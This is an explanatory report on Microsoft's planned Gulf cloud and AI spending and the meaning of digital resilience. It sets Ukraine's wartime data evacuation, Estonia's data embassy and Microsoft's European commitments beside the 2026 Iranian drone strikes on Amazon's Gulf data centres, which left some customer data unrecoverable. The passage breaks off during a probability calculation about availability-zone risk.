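# Digital resilience in Microsoft's 2026 Gulf cloud and AI strategy during the Iran war

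## Cloud regions and Microsoft's Gulf build-out before the war

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, told Reuters on 23 September 2026 that the company would spend more than $10 billion in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030 (Geo News, *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience*, 2026). The war with Iran, which began on 28 February, was still going on. Iranian drones had hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE belonging to Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. Eight days before Smith spoke, Amazon had said that it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of its UAE sites. Smith said Microsoft was keeping every investment it had planned before the war and adding more. He also made digital resilience a key part of the strategy, meaning the ability to keep data and essential digital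 services available, or restore them quickly, after an attack or disaster. How cloud services work, and what Microsoft already had in the Gulf when the war started, help explain why it would put more computing into a place where data centres have become targets and how much protection the money can buy.

### Regions, zones and copies

A ministry or company that uses a cloud service rents computers from a provider and reaches them over a network instead of running its own. Microsoft's cloud platform is Azure. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the best-known hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centres on a very large scale.

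On a page for its UAE customers, Microsoft defines a data centre as a collection of buildings that houses a group of connected computers and has its own location, power and network. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area that the provider sells as one location. The region a customer chooses usually determines which country their data is stored in. Many governments and banks have little choice of region because they are subject to data residency rules, which are laws or contract terms that require certain data to stay in a given country.

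A cloud region may contain several availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. *Microsoft Announces Launch of Qatar Azure Cloud Region* (Oladimeji, 2022) quotes Microsoft's description of zones as "unique physical data center locations with independent power, network, and cooling". This separation is meant to keep the other zones running when one has a fault. The usual examples are peacetime faults, such as the power cuts and bad weather mentioned in SceneNow's *Microsoft to Launch Saudi Arabia Data Centre Region in 2026*. Engineers can treat burst cooling pipes in two zones as more or less unrelated events, so the chance of losing both zones in the same hour is tiny. This reasoning does not apply to deliberate attacks, because an enemy can target two zones on the same night.

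Zones help only customers whose systems run, or at least have a copy, in more than one of them. The method of replication, the continuous copying of data between sites, depends on the distance between them. Between zones a few kilometres or tens of kilometres apart, the provider can copy synchronously, so the system confirms a payment or a form to the user only once the copies exist. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a zone 50 kilometres away adds a round trip of about half a millisecond to each confirmation. A round trip between Dubai and western Europe takes at least 50 milliseconds, and a busy database slows badly if it has to wait that long for every entry. Replication between distant regions is therefore normally asynchronous. The system confirms the entry at once and sends the copy afterwards, so any data not yet copied when the first site fails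 is lost.

A backup, unlike a replica, is a copy of the data from a particular moment, which the customer keeps apart from the running system. Replication also copies mistakes. If a clerk deletes a table or an intruder encrypts it, the replica soon has the same damage, and only an older backup still holds the data. Failover means switching a service to a standby copy at another site when the first site fails. Besides the data, the customer needs machines at the second site, a matching version of the software, and a way to send users there.

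A hypothetical city office issues trade licences from a system in Dubai and makes a backup every midnight, which it keeps in Abu Dhabi. It receives 40 applications an hour from eight in the morning. If a strike destroys the Dubai machines at two in the afternoon, the office loses the 240 applications received since eight and needs ten hours to set up new machines and load the backup. If it also pays for a standby system in Abu Dhabi, with a replica that runs five minutes behind, it loses three or four applications and reopens in twenty minutes.

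The recovery point objective is the maximum amount of recent data, measured in time, that an organisation decides in advance it can accept losing. The recovery time objective is the longest it accepts a service being down. If the licence office has chosen fifteen minutes for the first and one hour for the second, the nightly backup misses both, since it was fourteen hours old at the time of the strike and took ten hours to restore. The standby meets both, but it needs a second set of machines that does little on an ordinary day. An office that has never rehearsed a failover does not know whether it can meet these targets.

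The outcome in this example also depends on where the second copy is stored. If both copies were in the same Dubai zone, the office would lose both. If they were in two Dubai zones, the data would survive a strike on one building but might not survive a wider attack on the city. A copy in Abu Dhabi would survive the loss of Dubai. A copy in Europe would survive the loss of every site in the UAE, but a data residency rule may forbid storing one there. The customer's options depend on where the provider has built data centers.

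### Microsoft's Gulf regions on 27 February 2026

Just before the war, Microsoft sold cloud services from three regions in the Gulf, two in the UAE and one in Qatar. It had also finished building a region in Saudi Arabia and announced plans to build one in Kuwait, but neither had opened to customers by late November 2026.

| Region | Place | Availability zones | Paired region | Opened to customers |
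|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE North | Dubai | Three | UAE Central | 2019 |
| UAE Central | Abu Dhabi | None | UAE North | 2019 (restricted access) |
| Qatar Central | Doha | Three | None | August 2022 |
| Saudi Arabia East | Dammam, Eastern Province | Three | None | Not by 28 November 2026 |
| Kuwait | – | – | – | Intention announced March 2025 |

The UAE regions are the oldest. Microsoft announced them in March 2018 and opened them in 2019, becoming the first of the three big American providers with data centres in the Middle East, according to Datacenter Dynamics' *Microsoft opens first Middle Eastern Azure regions*. Microsoft's own announcement confirmed that Azure and Office 365 were generally available from both regions. ServerNews' *К 2030 году Microsoft инвестирует в страны Персидского залива $10 млрд* (2026), a Russian trade report, also dates the Dubai region to 2019 and lists three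 availability zones there. The zones may be newer than the region, though, because Microsoft's page for UAE customers describes them in the future tense: the regions "will consist of three availability zones in Dubai".

As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Azure regions list* shows availability zones in UAE North but none in UAE Central. Customers must apply to use UAE Central, which Microsoft reserves for particular purposes such as disaster recovery within the same area. Microsoft pairs the two regions so that one can hold copies for the other. A customer in Dubai can therefore keep a second copy in Abu Dhabi, some 130 kilometres away, without sending data abroad. This satisfies a data residency rule and protects against a fire or a flood. It offers less protection against a state with long-range drones, which can reach both cities equally well. A customer who fails over to Abu Dhabi also has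 no availability zones to fall back on while the service runs there.

Microsoft cautions in the same list that some of its services may not support zones even in a region that has them, so a customer in a region with three zones still has to check each service it uses.

Qatar Central, in Doha, opened in August 2022. Oladimeji reported the launch on 19 August, while Microsoft's own notice is dated 31 August (Microsoft, 2022), the day of the official ceremony (MCIT, 2022). When Qatar's communications ministry and Microsoft announced an expansion of the region in June 2024, 143 government and semi-government bodies had moved to Azure, and 43 were using its data analysis and AI services (MCIT, 2024).

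Like Microsoft's regions in Italy, Poland and Spain, Qatar Central has no paired region, though customers can still arrange copies in any other Azure region. Because it is Qatar's only Azure region, anything that must survive the loss of Doha needs a copy in another country or outside Azure. A ministry with residency obligations would first have to determine which of these options the law allows.

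Saudi Arabia had no working Azure region when the war began. Microsoft had announced that construction was complete on three sites and that it expected to open them in 2026; ServerNews puts the end of construction in 2024. On 10 February 2026, eighteen days before the first strikes, Microsoft confirmed that customers would be able to run their systems there from the fourth quarter of the year. *Azure Saudi Arabia Region* (2026), a technical blog, gives this date and advises Saudi organisations that were using UAE North and other nearby regions in the meantime. A strike on Dubai, where UAE North is located, would therefore have been a problem for Saudi organisations too.

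Microsoft (2026) became more precise on 31 August, six months into the war, when it announced that Saudi Arabia East, in the Eastern Province, would be available in November with three zones. It limited the promise to "supported" services and "eligible" workloads and did not name a day. As far as public records showed, the region was still not open on 28 November. آيفينيكس's *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026), a status check by the software company iFynx, found the region on Microsoft's list marked "coming soon", with three zones, a location in Dammam and no paired region. iFynx did not take this as proof of a delay, since providers often update such pages only on the day a region opens. A moderator on Microsoft's own question forum had also warned in August that the fourth quarter was a target and not a confirmed date. An opening in December would still meet Microsoft's pre-war timetable,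 so the Saudi region so far offers no sign that the fighting has deterred the company.

Microsoft is later to Saudi Arabia than some of its rivals. Google has run a region in Dammam since November 2023, according to iFynx, and Amazon was aiming for December 2026. Oracle has regions in Jeddah and Riyadh, and markets them for disaster recovery inside the country. A Saudi organization that may not send data abroad can therefore use Oracle to keep copies in two distant cities. With Saudi Arabia East alone, Microsoft can offer that customer three zones in a single province on the Gulf coast.

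The Kuwaiti region is the least advanced. Microsoft (2025) announced on 6 March 2025 that it intended to establish an Azure region there, alongside a partnership agreement with the government. The June 2026 list has no entry for Kuwait, but it also omits the finished Saudi region, so the omission proves little. ServerNews still described the project as a plan in September. Arab Times' *Kuwait PM attends opening of Microsoft's digital innovation center* (2026) reported that Microsoft opened an innovation and digital transformation centre in Kuwait on 15 November 2026, but this is not a cloud region.

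### The UAE programme and G42

Most of what Microsoft has disclosed about its Gulf spending concerns the UAE. In November 2025, four months before the war, Microsoft described a $15.2 billion programme running from 2023 to the end of 2029. It stressed that it would spend this money in the UAE and had not raised it there. The company split the total into spending up to the end of 2025 and spending after that, and for each period it separated capital expenditure (money for lasting assets such as buildings and chips) from operating costs.

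| | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 to 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in G42 | $1.5 billion | – |
| Capital expenditure on AI and cloud data centres | more than $4.6 billion | more than $5.5 billion |
| Local operating expenses and cost of goods sold | more than $1.2 billion | almost $2.4 billion |
| Total | just over $7.3 billion | more than $7.9 billion |

About two thirds of the $15.2 billion is for data centres and what goes into them. Close to a quarter is operating costs, which a reader of the headline figure might not think of as investment. Capital expenditure comes to at least $1.5 billion a year in the first period and a little under $1.4 billion a year in the second, while operating costs rise from about $0.4 billion a year to $0.6 billion. Before the war, Microsoft was therefore planning to keep building in the UAE at roughly the rate it had already reached, while spending more each year to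 run what it had built.

Microsoft said it was expanding to meet demand. In its own survey of AI use, the UAE ranked first in the world, with 59.4 percent of the population using generative AI, just ahead of Singapore. The company said its difficulty there was keeping up with customers rather than building too early. These are a seller's claims about its own market, but Microsoft's spending up to 2025 suggests that it believed them.

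In 2024 Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42, an Abu Dhabi company that Microsoft describes as the UAE's "sovereign AI company". The purchase came with a board seat, which Smith now holds, according to Geo News. Smith, who announced Microsoft's plans in the Gulf, is therefore also a director of one of its main partners there, which is relevant when he speaks about the region's prospects. Alongside the purchase, the two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a binding contract between two private firms, which they drew up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Both commit to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer identity checks.

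In the same week of November 2025, Microsoft and G42 announced another 200 megawatts of data-centre capacity in the UAE, which G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers would supply. They expected the first of it to come online before the end of 2026. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw because power, more than floor space, limits how many AI chips a site can run.

Large AI models are trained and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from the American company Nvidia. Companies need an export licence from the US Commerce Department to ship advanced GPUs to the UAE. By November 2025, Microsoft had used licences obtained under the Biden administration to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more, with updated security conditions.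 Microsoft said it was the first company to receive such licences for the UAE from that administration in 2025.

Both figures are in equivalents of the A100, an older chip. Shipments under the newer licences involve Nvidia's GB300, which does the work of several A100s, so the number of physical chips is well below 60,400. Microsoft already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE and has permission to ship the other 60,400. If all of it arrives, the company's licensed AI capacity there will nearly quadruple.

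Microsoft uses these chips to offer its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others to customers in the UAE. Failover is harder for these AI services than it was for the licence office. A ministry can restore its files from a copy in a second region, but an AI service that works on them can resume there only if that region has suitable chips with spare capacity. The licences Microsoft described in 2025 are for the UAE and do not provide for standby chips in Doha or Dammam.

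## Digital resilience in Ukraine and Europe, 2022 to 2025

Microsoft had been using the term digital resilience for at least four years when Smith applied it to the Gulf. In Ukraine it meant moving government data out of reach of Russian missiles, while in the European Union it came to mean keeping services running if a government, most likely the American one, ordered Microsoft to stop them.

### Moving Ukraine's government data abroad

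Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022), a report with a foreword by Smith, appeared four months into the Russian invasion. According to the report, the Ukrainian government ran entirely on servers in its own buildings a week before the invasion. A longstanding data protection law prohibited authorities from using the public cloud (data centres that a provider shares among many customers). Parliament amended the law on 17 February 2022. Microsoft says this allowed Ukraine to "evacuate" critical data to data centres across Europe.

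The sequence in the Ukrainian legal texts is messier. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2021) traced the ban on processing personal data in clouds abroad to a sentence that parliament had added to a bill on public registers. The firm believed that the authorities had not intended such a broad ban. It took effect on 15 December 2021, ten weeks before the war began. Parliament voted the next day to remove it, but the speaker had still not signed that bill by mid-January. Ukraine may also have had older restrictions on state systems. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recalls a requirement to keep certain government data, and some private data, on servers in the country.

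The law that the Verkhovna Rada passed in February, *Про хмарні послуги* ("On Cloud Services"), removed the December ban, but only from September 2022, six months after publication. Article 11 also kept the state's most important data, including the land and company registers, out of clouds abroad.

The cabinet first allowed state and local authorities to place their systems in clouds outside Ukraine on 12 March, after the invasion, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*. Three days later parliament passed *Про внесення змін до деяких законів України*, amendments that allowed registers and their backups to be kept in foreign clouds during martial law and for six months afterwards. They also let the state keep encrypted backups in Ukrainian embassies. The official gazette did not publish the amendments until 30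 June, and they took effect the next day, so the cabinet's resolution seems to have been the only legal basis for the first months of the move.

Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the move as minister of digital transformation, gives much the same account as Microsoft. He wrote in February 2025 that the February law had allowed the transfer of registers abroad, as dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services* reported, but this is inconsistent with Article 11. The discrepancy matters because it means that Ukraine did not have its rules ready in time and overrode them sixteen days into the war. It could do so because its ministries were still working and its networks still reached Europe.

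Within ten weeks, the ministry and more than 90 chief digital transformation officers had worked with Microsoft to transfer many of central government's most important operations. The transfer covered 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies. Microsoft committed $107 million of free technology services to it, part of $239 million in aid for Ukraine up to June 2022. Total support had passed $700 million by June 2026, when the company extended its free cloud services to the end of 2027 (Microsoft, 2026). These figures are Microsoft's own and include services as well as money.

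George Dubinskiy, then Ukraine's deputy minister of digital transformation, said in the war's first months that around 150 registers or backup copies had gone abroad or were under discussion, according to GigaLaw's *Ukrainian Government Officials Start Storing Data Outside Country*. In February 2025, Fedorov counted more than 100 registers and other systems. His figure is lower but firmer because it excludes anything still under negotiation.

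Microsoft and the Ukrainian government both reported a missile attack on a government data centre early in the war. Dubinskiy's account is more useful because he spoke for the customer, the Ukrainian government, and gave the order of events. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Amid Russian invasion, Ukrainian government moves data to Poland*, he said Russian missiles damaged the building after the government had moved the data to a cloud in another country. Ukraine first moved data to the west of the country and later sent it abroad, some of it to a private cloud in Poland.

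In Microsoft's *Old Assumptions Won't Protect Us* (2025), the head of Microsoft Ukraine recalled that bombing had destroyed or disabled the data centre of a state-owned grid operator that had already moved to Azure. The operator's data was safe, but its staff had to drive around the country with satellite dishes on their cars to reach it and keep the grid in balance. Kherson National Technical University moved more than 20 terabytes of student records, research and core systems to the cloud during the Russian occupation of the city, and kept teaching online after it lost its campus.

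Microsoft concluded from this that a country's digital resilience in wartime depends on "the ability quickly to move data outside the country" while still connecting to it and relying on it. It thought the sovereign data centres that some governments were building inside their borders had some appeal in peacetime but did not meet the needs of a war. Microsoft sells the alternative, but the missile damage supports its argument. The evidence is weaker for its claim that moving to the cloud helped blunt Russian cyberattacks, because the same report also credits better threat detection and protective software, and the effects are hard to separate.

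Ukraine kept control of the government data it stored abroad. The Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's resolution of 30 December, *Деякі питання забезпечення функціонування державних інформаційних ресурсів* (2022), required agencies to get the security service's approval before signing with a foreign provider. Agencies had to encrypt confidential information in their backups, and only they or their administrators could have access to the keys. The scheme did not cover official information or state secrets. The resolution also required agencies to return all the data to Ukraine within six months of the end of martial law. In February 2025, the government dropped this requirement and issued new rules that let the data remain abroad after the war.

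### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Encryption stops a foreign host from reading a state's data, but not from seizing the machines or switching them off. Five years before the invasion, Estonia had used a data embassy to deal with that problem. A data embassy stores one state's data in another country under legal protections that both agree to.

Estonia runs much of its government online and has no paper backup for some of its records. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 prompted public debate about what would happen to this data in a military crisis, according to Euronews (2019). Estonia settled on a room of servers in a Luxembourg data centre rated Tier 4, the highest level for reliability.

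e-Estonia's *Data embassy* explains that the servers hold backups and can also run the most critical services if the systems in Estonia fail. An official fact sheet from e-Estonia (2020) describes real-time copies for some datasets and periodic backups for others. In the terms used for the Dubai licence office, Estonia can set a different recovery point objective for each dataset.

Prime ministers Jüri Ratas and Xavier Bettel signed the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* on 20 June 2017. Its preamble invokes the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the treaty behind the immunity of ordinary embassies, but finds it insufficient for hosting data. The two states therefore wrote the protections out:

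- Luxembourg leases the room to Estonia, and no Luxembourg official, judge, soldier or police officer may enter without Estonian approval. The treaty presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency.
- The equipment belongs to Estonia and is immune from every form of legal process.
- The data counts as Estonian state archives, which no one may search, requisition or seize.
- Luxembourg must protect the room as well as it protects its own, and give it the same priority as a diplomatic mission if communications fail.

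Either side can withdraw, but only with 24 months' notice, which gives Estonia time to move the archives. Even then, Luxembourg may hand them only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must guard them like its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia comes forward. The treaty does not mention occupation, but this clause would fit a case where Estonia had lost control of its territory and rival authorities claimed its records.

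This arrangement goes further than renting space in a foreign cloud, where the provider owns the machines and the host country's courts can reach them. Microsoft and Estonia had explored whether a commercial cloud could serve the same purpose. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* reports that the project found moving and running selected government services in the cloud technically feasible and largely consistent with Estonian law. Immunity also depends on the host state, however, and Estonia needed a treaty to secure it from Luxembourg.

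Monaco followed with its own agreement in July 2021. Its territory of about two square kilometres was too small for a second site far enough from the first to survive a natural disaster, as the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* notes.

A data embassy agreement binds only the two governments that sign it, so it gives no protection from a third state's missiles beyond the host country's location and defences. Luxembourg is a good host for Estonia partly because it lies more than 1,000 kilometres from the nearest Russian territory, the exclave of Kaliningrad.

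### The European commitments of April 2025

By 2025, some of Microsoft's European customers saw the company's nationality as a risk. Trade disputes with the Trump administration had raised the possibility that the US government might order American firms to cut off services. On 30 April, Smith promised in Brussels that Microsoft would fight any such order, according to an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, *Microsoft Pledges to Protect European Operations and Unveils Data Center Expansion* (2025).

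Microsoft published five commitments that day. They included a 40 percent increase in its European data-centre capacity over two years. The commitment on digital resilience dealt mainly with law and corporate control. Microsoft said it would add a clause to all its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. The clause would bind the American parent company as well as its subsidiaries to "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, using every legal means available, including going to court. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026), two Microsoft executives, say in their progress report *One year on* that the company has since made this promise legally binding in those contracts.

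The clause requires Microsoft to contest an order, but not to win, and the published wording does not promise that services will stay up during the case. A ministry could therefore lose its email for a month without any breach by Microsoft. The promise covers only national governments and the Commission, so it excludes companies and apparently cities and regions.

If a court upheld an order, Microsoft planned for European partners to take over operations, using backup copies of its code from a secure store in Switzerland and legal rights to run it. It already had such arrangements with two partners, Bleu in France (a joint venture of Capgemini and Orange) and Delos Cloud in Germany (a subsidiary of SAP). Both offer sovereign clouds, which run Microsoft's technology with added technical and legal controls for the customer. Microsoft said only that it would pursue such arrangements for its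 much larger public cloud. By April 2026 it had launched a resiliency partnership with Delos. Besides having the code, a partner taking over a public cloud would have to staff the data centres, replace broken hardware and write its own security updates.

Microsoft also put its European data-centre operations under a board of only European nationals. The board is subject to European law, but the parent company is still based in the United States and must follow American orders, which is why the clause and the partners are needed.

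Analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2025) asked whether the commitments were "more theatre or reality" and noted that leaving Microsoft's cloud is difficult and expensive for customers. Customers who cannot leave easily need such promises more, and a company has a commercial reason to make them if it fears customers might otherwise never sign. No government has yet issued the kind of order the clause describes, so its value in court is unknown.

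In the same document, Microsoft cited the Ukrainian evacuation as an example of what a broad network of data centres can do. But the Ukrainian and European cases involve different threats, and protection against one does not protect against the other. In Ukraine, the threat was to buildings, and data could be moved to a foreign company's data centres. In the European case, the threat is that an order could stop the company from supplying the service, and copies in ten Azure regions would be of little use if one order covered them all. A lawsuit might block such an order, but it would not help a data centre hit by a missile.

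### Applying the Ukrainian precedent to the Gulf

The danger in the Gulf since February 2026 has been mainly physical, so Ukraine is the better guide. *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (Warner, 2026) describes the September plan as spending to shore up the region's digital resilience. Geo News reported that part of the money is to go into cloud and AI infrastructure there. Under Microsoft's 2022 definition, more capacity inside a threatened country provides wartime resilience only if the customer also has a usable copy outside it.

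The comparison partly favours Microsoft. In 2022 it had no cloud region in Ukraine, and the state was moving from servers in government basements and offices to professionally run data centres. Gulf governments already use such data centres, and a customer with copies in three zones is better placed than a ministry with one server room. Local capacity also keeps daily services fast, satisfies data residency rules, and gives a customer somewhere to restore its systems when one site fails. If Microsoft left, many customers would have to rely on a single local provider or their own machines.

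Ukraine had a geographic advantage, however, because it could send data across its western border to Poland, a NATO member, where a Russian strike on a data centre would have risked a much wider war. A customer in Dubai has no such neighbour. Iranian drones had hit both Bahrain and the UAE, so a copy in Doha or Dammam might face the same attacker. For similar protection, a Gulf state has to send data considerably further, accept the longer delay, and rely on international cables.

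Whether Ukraine's approach would work elsewhere also depends on the kind of computing. Registers and university records are fairly small. Kherson's 20 terabytes would take about two days to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second. The AI services that Microsoft is adding in the UAE depend on chips as well as data. Chips cannot be sent over a network, so moving the data out as Ukraine did would not by itself keep those services running.

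## Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres, March to September 2026

On the second day of the war, a strike set fire to an Amazon data centre in the UAE. Within five weeks, Iranian attacks had disabled parts of both of Amazon's cloud regions in the Gulf. Like Amazon, Microsoft sells protection based on several availability zones within one region. It offers this in Dubai and Doha, and soon will in Dammam. The experience of Amazon's customers is therefore the best guide to what Microsoft's customers could expect.

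### The war in the Gulf states

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first strikes. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases across the Middle East, and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz. It said any country that let Iran's enemies use its territory would be a legitimate target. All four countries in Microsoft's September plan came under attack, as did Bahrain and Oman.

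The UAE faced more missiles and drones than any other country. By 10 May, its forces had intercepted 551 ballistic missiles, 29 cruise missiles and 2,265 drones. In the three days to 2 March, the defence ministry detected 689 drones and intercepted 645, or about 94 percent, leaving 44 that were not intercepted. Drones, missiles and falling debris damaged Dubai's airport, the oil port of Fujairah, the gas complex at Habshan and an aluminium smelter in Abu Dhabi, whose owner said restoring production could take a year. A fire after a drone strike also forced the country's largest refinery to shut.

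A ceasefire began on 8 April, though Iran attacked the UAE again on 4 May. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war on 17 June, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. In September the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, launched an offensive that spread the crisis to the Bab al-Mandab Strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea.

Geo News reported that by the time Smith spoke on 23 September, the UAE had been "largely spared attacks since May", while several other Gulf countries still faced threats. Two of Microsoft's three open Gulf regions are in the UAE, so the lull made further spending there easier to defend. It had lasted through more than two months of renewed fighting elsewhere, but no settlement with Iran guaranteed it would continue.

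### The first strikes, 1 and 2 March

Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Each region had three availability zones. AWS labels the UAE zones mec1-az1, mec1-az2 and mec1-az3.

At about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March, "objects" struck the data centre in mec1-az2 and started a fire, according to an AWS status notice quoted by 404 Media. The fire department shut off the building's power supply and its backup generators. Customers also reported outages in mec1-az3.

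The Bahrain region began to fail the next morning, a little over 17 hours after the first strike, and one of its zones went out of service. The times come from *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), the incident log of Alkira, a networking company with services in both regions.

AWS first described the disruption in the UAE as a localised power outage. It took nearly 36 hours to name drone strikes as the cause and declined to answer questions outside its status page, according to The Stack. Late on 2 March, AWS said drones had "directly struck" two of its UAE data centres and another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, Fortune (2026) reported. The strikes had damaged the buildings' structure and cut power to the equipment, and in some places the water used to fight the fires had done further damage. Water can ruin servers and electrical gear that the blast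 and flames never reached, and engineers have to inspect all of it before they can safely restore power. That day, AWS expected recovery to take "at least a day".

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which runs Iran's missile programme, claimed responsibility. It said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, Haranas reported. A claim made afterwards does not prove that the Guards chose each building in advance, and the drone in Bahrain missed. But two direct hits on one company's data centres are unlikely to have been a coincidence.

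The stated reason for the strikes also applies to Amazon's rivals. Since December 2022, the Pentagon has bought cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a single programme. Iran had threatened Microsoft and Nvidia by the second week of March, according to Tom's Hardware. On 2 April, the Guards said they had targeted an Oracle data centre in Dubai. An attack two days later caused minor damage to Oracle's building there.

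### How the outage affected customers

According to The National (2026), AWS said the damage had impaired services that businesses, financial institutions and government entities relied on, but did not name them. From 4 March, AWS sent detailed updates privately to affected customers instead of publishing them, according to Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026). Much of the public record therefore comes from software companies that rent machines from AWS and report faults to their own customers.

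Red Hat, which runs a service for managing applications on AWS, reported on 3 March that the AWS management console was working again but most of the underlying services were still offline. Customers could log in and see their systems, but often could not restart them. Aiven, which runs databases for other companies, stopped creating new databases in both regions and advised customers to move to a stable region. It then marked the incident as resolved on its status page because it could do nothing more until AWS had repaired the regions.

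Some problems appeared only months later. Grafana, which makes monitoring software for computer systems, still listed a complete outage of its UAE service on 27 May in *Complete outage in prod-me-central-1* (2026). The service's security certificates, which let a user's computer confirm that it has reached the right server, were due to expire three days later. Grafana had loaded new ones, but the damaged region could not distribute them to every machine that needed them. A surviving server can thus become unusable when routine maintenance in its region stops.

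Soon after the first strikes, AWS advised customers to move their systems to other regions and use remote backups to restore anything they could not reach. The advice helped only customers who had a remote backup or could still copy their data out. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that customers, not AWS, are responsible for making remote backups.

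### The loss of Bahrain's second zone

After the first zone in Bahrain failed, the two remaining zones gave customers some time to act. Alkira logged a second zone failure at 13:07 UTC on what was evidently 23 March, three weeks after the first, and passed on AWS's strong recommendation to leave the Middle East regions. Reuters reported disruption from drone activity at the same time. Customers who watched only the public AWS dashboard could have missed the warning. According to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026), the dashboard did not list the disruption as a new event and still showed an update from 3 March.

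Another strike followed on 1 April. Bahrain's interior ministry said civil defence crews were putting out a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack, but did not name the company. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). The Guards had said the day before that they would target American companies.

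Accounts differ on when the second Bahrain zone was lost. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, dates its disruption to April and says the disruption took the whole region offline. Alkira's entry is more precise and was written at the time of the failure, so the zone was certainly having problems by 24 March. It may have kept working in part until the April strike disabled it.

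In internal messages in early April, Amazon described some zones in both regions as "hard down" and others as impaired but functioning, Tom's Hardware reported. The company told staff it had no timeline for a return to normal.

On 30 April, AWS told customers that restoration would take several months and repeated its advice to migrate, as Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reported. The status page listed 31 services as disrupted across the two regions. Some customers' systems in the UAE were still running normally, but AWS said the region as a whole could not "reliably support customer applications", according to Tom's Hardware.

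AWS also suspended billing in both regions. It had already waived all usage charges for March, at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers* (2026). AWS revenue was $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $14 billion a month, so the waiver came to roughly 1 percent of a month's sales, which Amazon could easily absorb. The waiver saved customers a month's charges, which might be a tiny fraction of what their stored records were worth.

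### The data Amazon could not recover

On 15 September, AWS published separate updates on the two regions. AWS said it had "exhausted every option" and could not restore access to data and resources that customers held only in Bahrain when the region became unavailable, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). The damage there extended across several zones. AWS said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

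In the UAE, the permanent loss was limited to data and resources held only in mec1-az2, the zone that caught fire on 1 March. As of September, AWS was still trying to recover resources in mec1-az1 and mec1-az3, along with services shared by the whole region. It was also replacing damaged infrastructure and had notified the authorities, according to a copy of its notice on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*. AWS's early reports had concentrated on mec1-az2 and mec1-az3, but it counted mec1-az1 among the affected zones too.

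AWS said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either by restoring backups or by copying data they could still reach. This is plausible after six months of outages and repeated advice to leave. But it doesn't show how much data was lost, because a region may have thousands of small customers who moved easily and a few large ones who could not. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that AWS has not said how much data was lost or how many customers lost it. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the loss was mainly old test systems or included records that a bank or ministry needed.

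Customers in Bahrain had much longer to react than those with data only in mec1-az2, who lost access to it on the first afternoon, one day after the war began. Bahrain customers who could still reach their data after the first strike had about three weeks to copy it elsewhere before the second zone failed. An organisation with a good emergency plan and a fast connection could have saved its Bahrain records in that time, but it needed to have copied its mec1-az2 records before the war.

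### Why the zones did not protect the data

The first strikes disabled two of Amazon's three UAE zones at once, which broke the recovery plans of customers who had spread their systems across zones, according to TeleGeography.

Losing a second zone does far more harm than losing the first because many storage systems and databases need a majority of their copies to record each change. A common design keeps one copy in each of three zones and accepts a change once two copies have recorded it. If one zone fails, the other two can still form a majority and continue working. If two fail, the system cannot confirm that the last copy is up to date, since the others may have recorded a payment that never reached it. It then usually stops accepting changes, even though one zone is intact. The surviving zone may also lack the capacity to run everything that the other two were running.

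AWS acknowledged this limit in its Bahrain update, saying the damage had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand". Public reports describe the failure of two Bahrain zones and contain little detail about the third, but AWS wrote off any data in the region that had no copy elsewhere.

The weakness was in an assumption about probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of three zones has a 0.001 chance of being destroyed in a given year, and that these events are independent, as peacetime faults more or less are. The chance of losing all three in the same year is then

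0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001,

or one in a billion. Now add a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that destroys all three zones together. The total risk becomes

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.000000001) ≈ 0.01,

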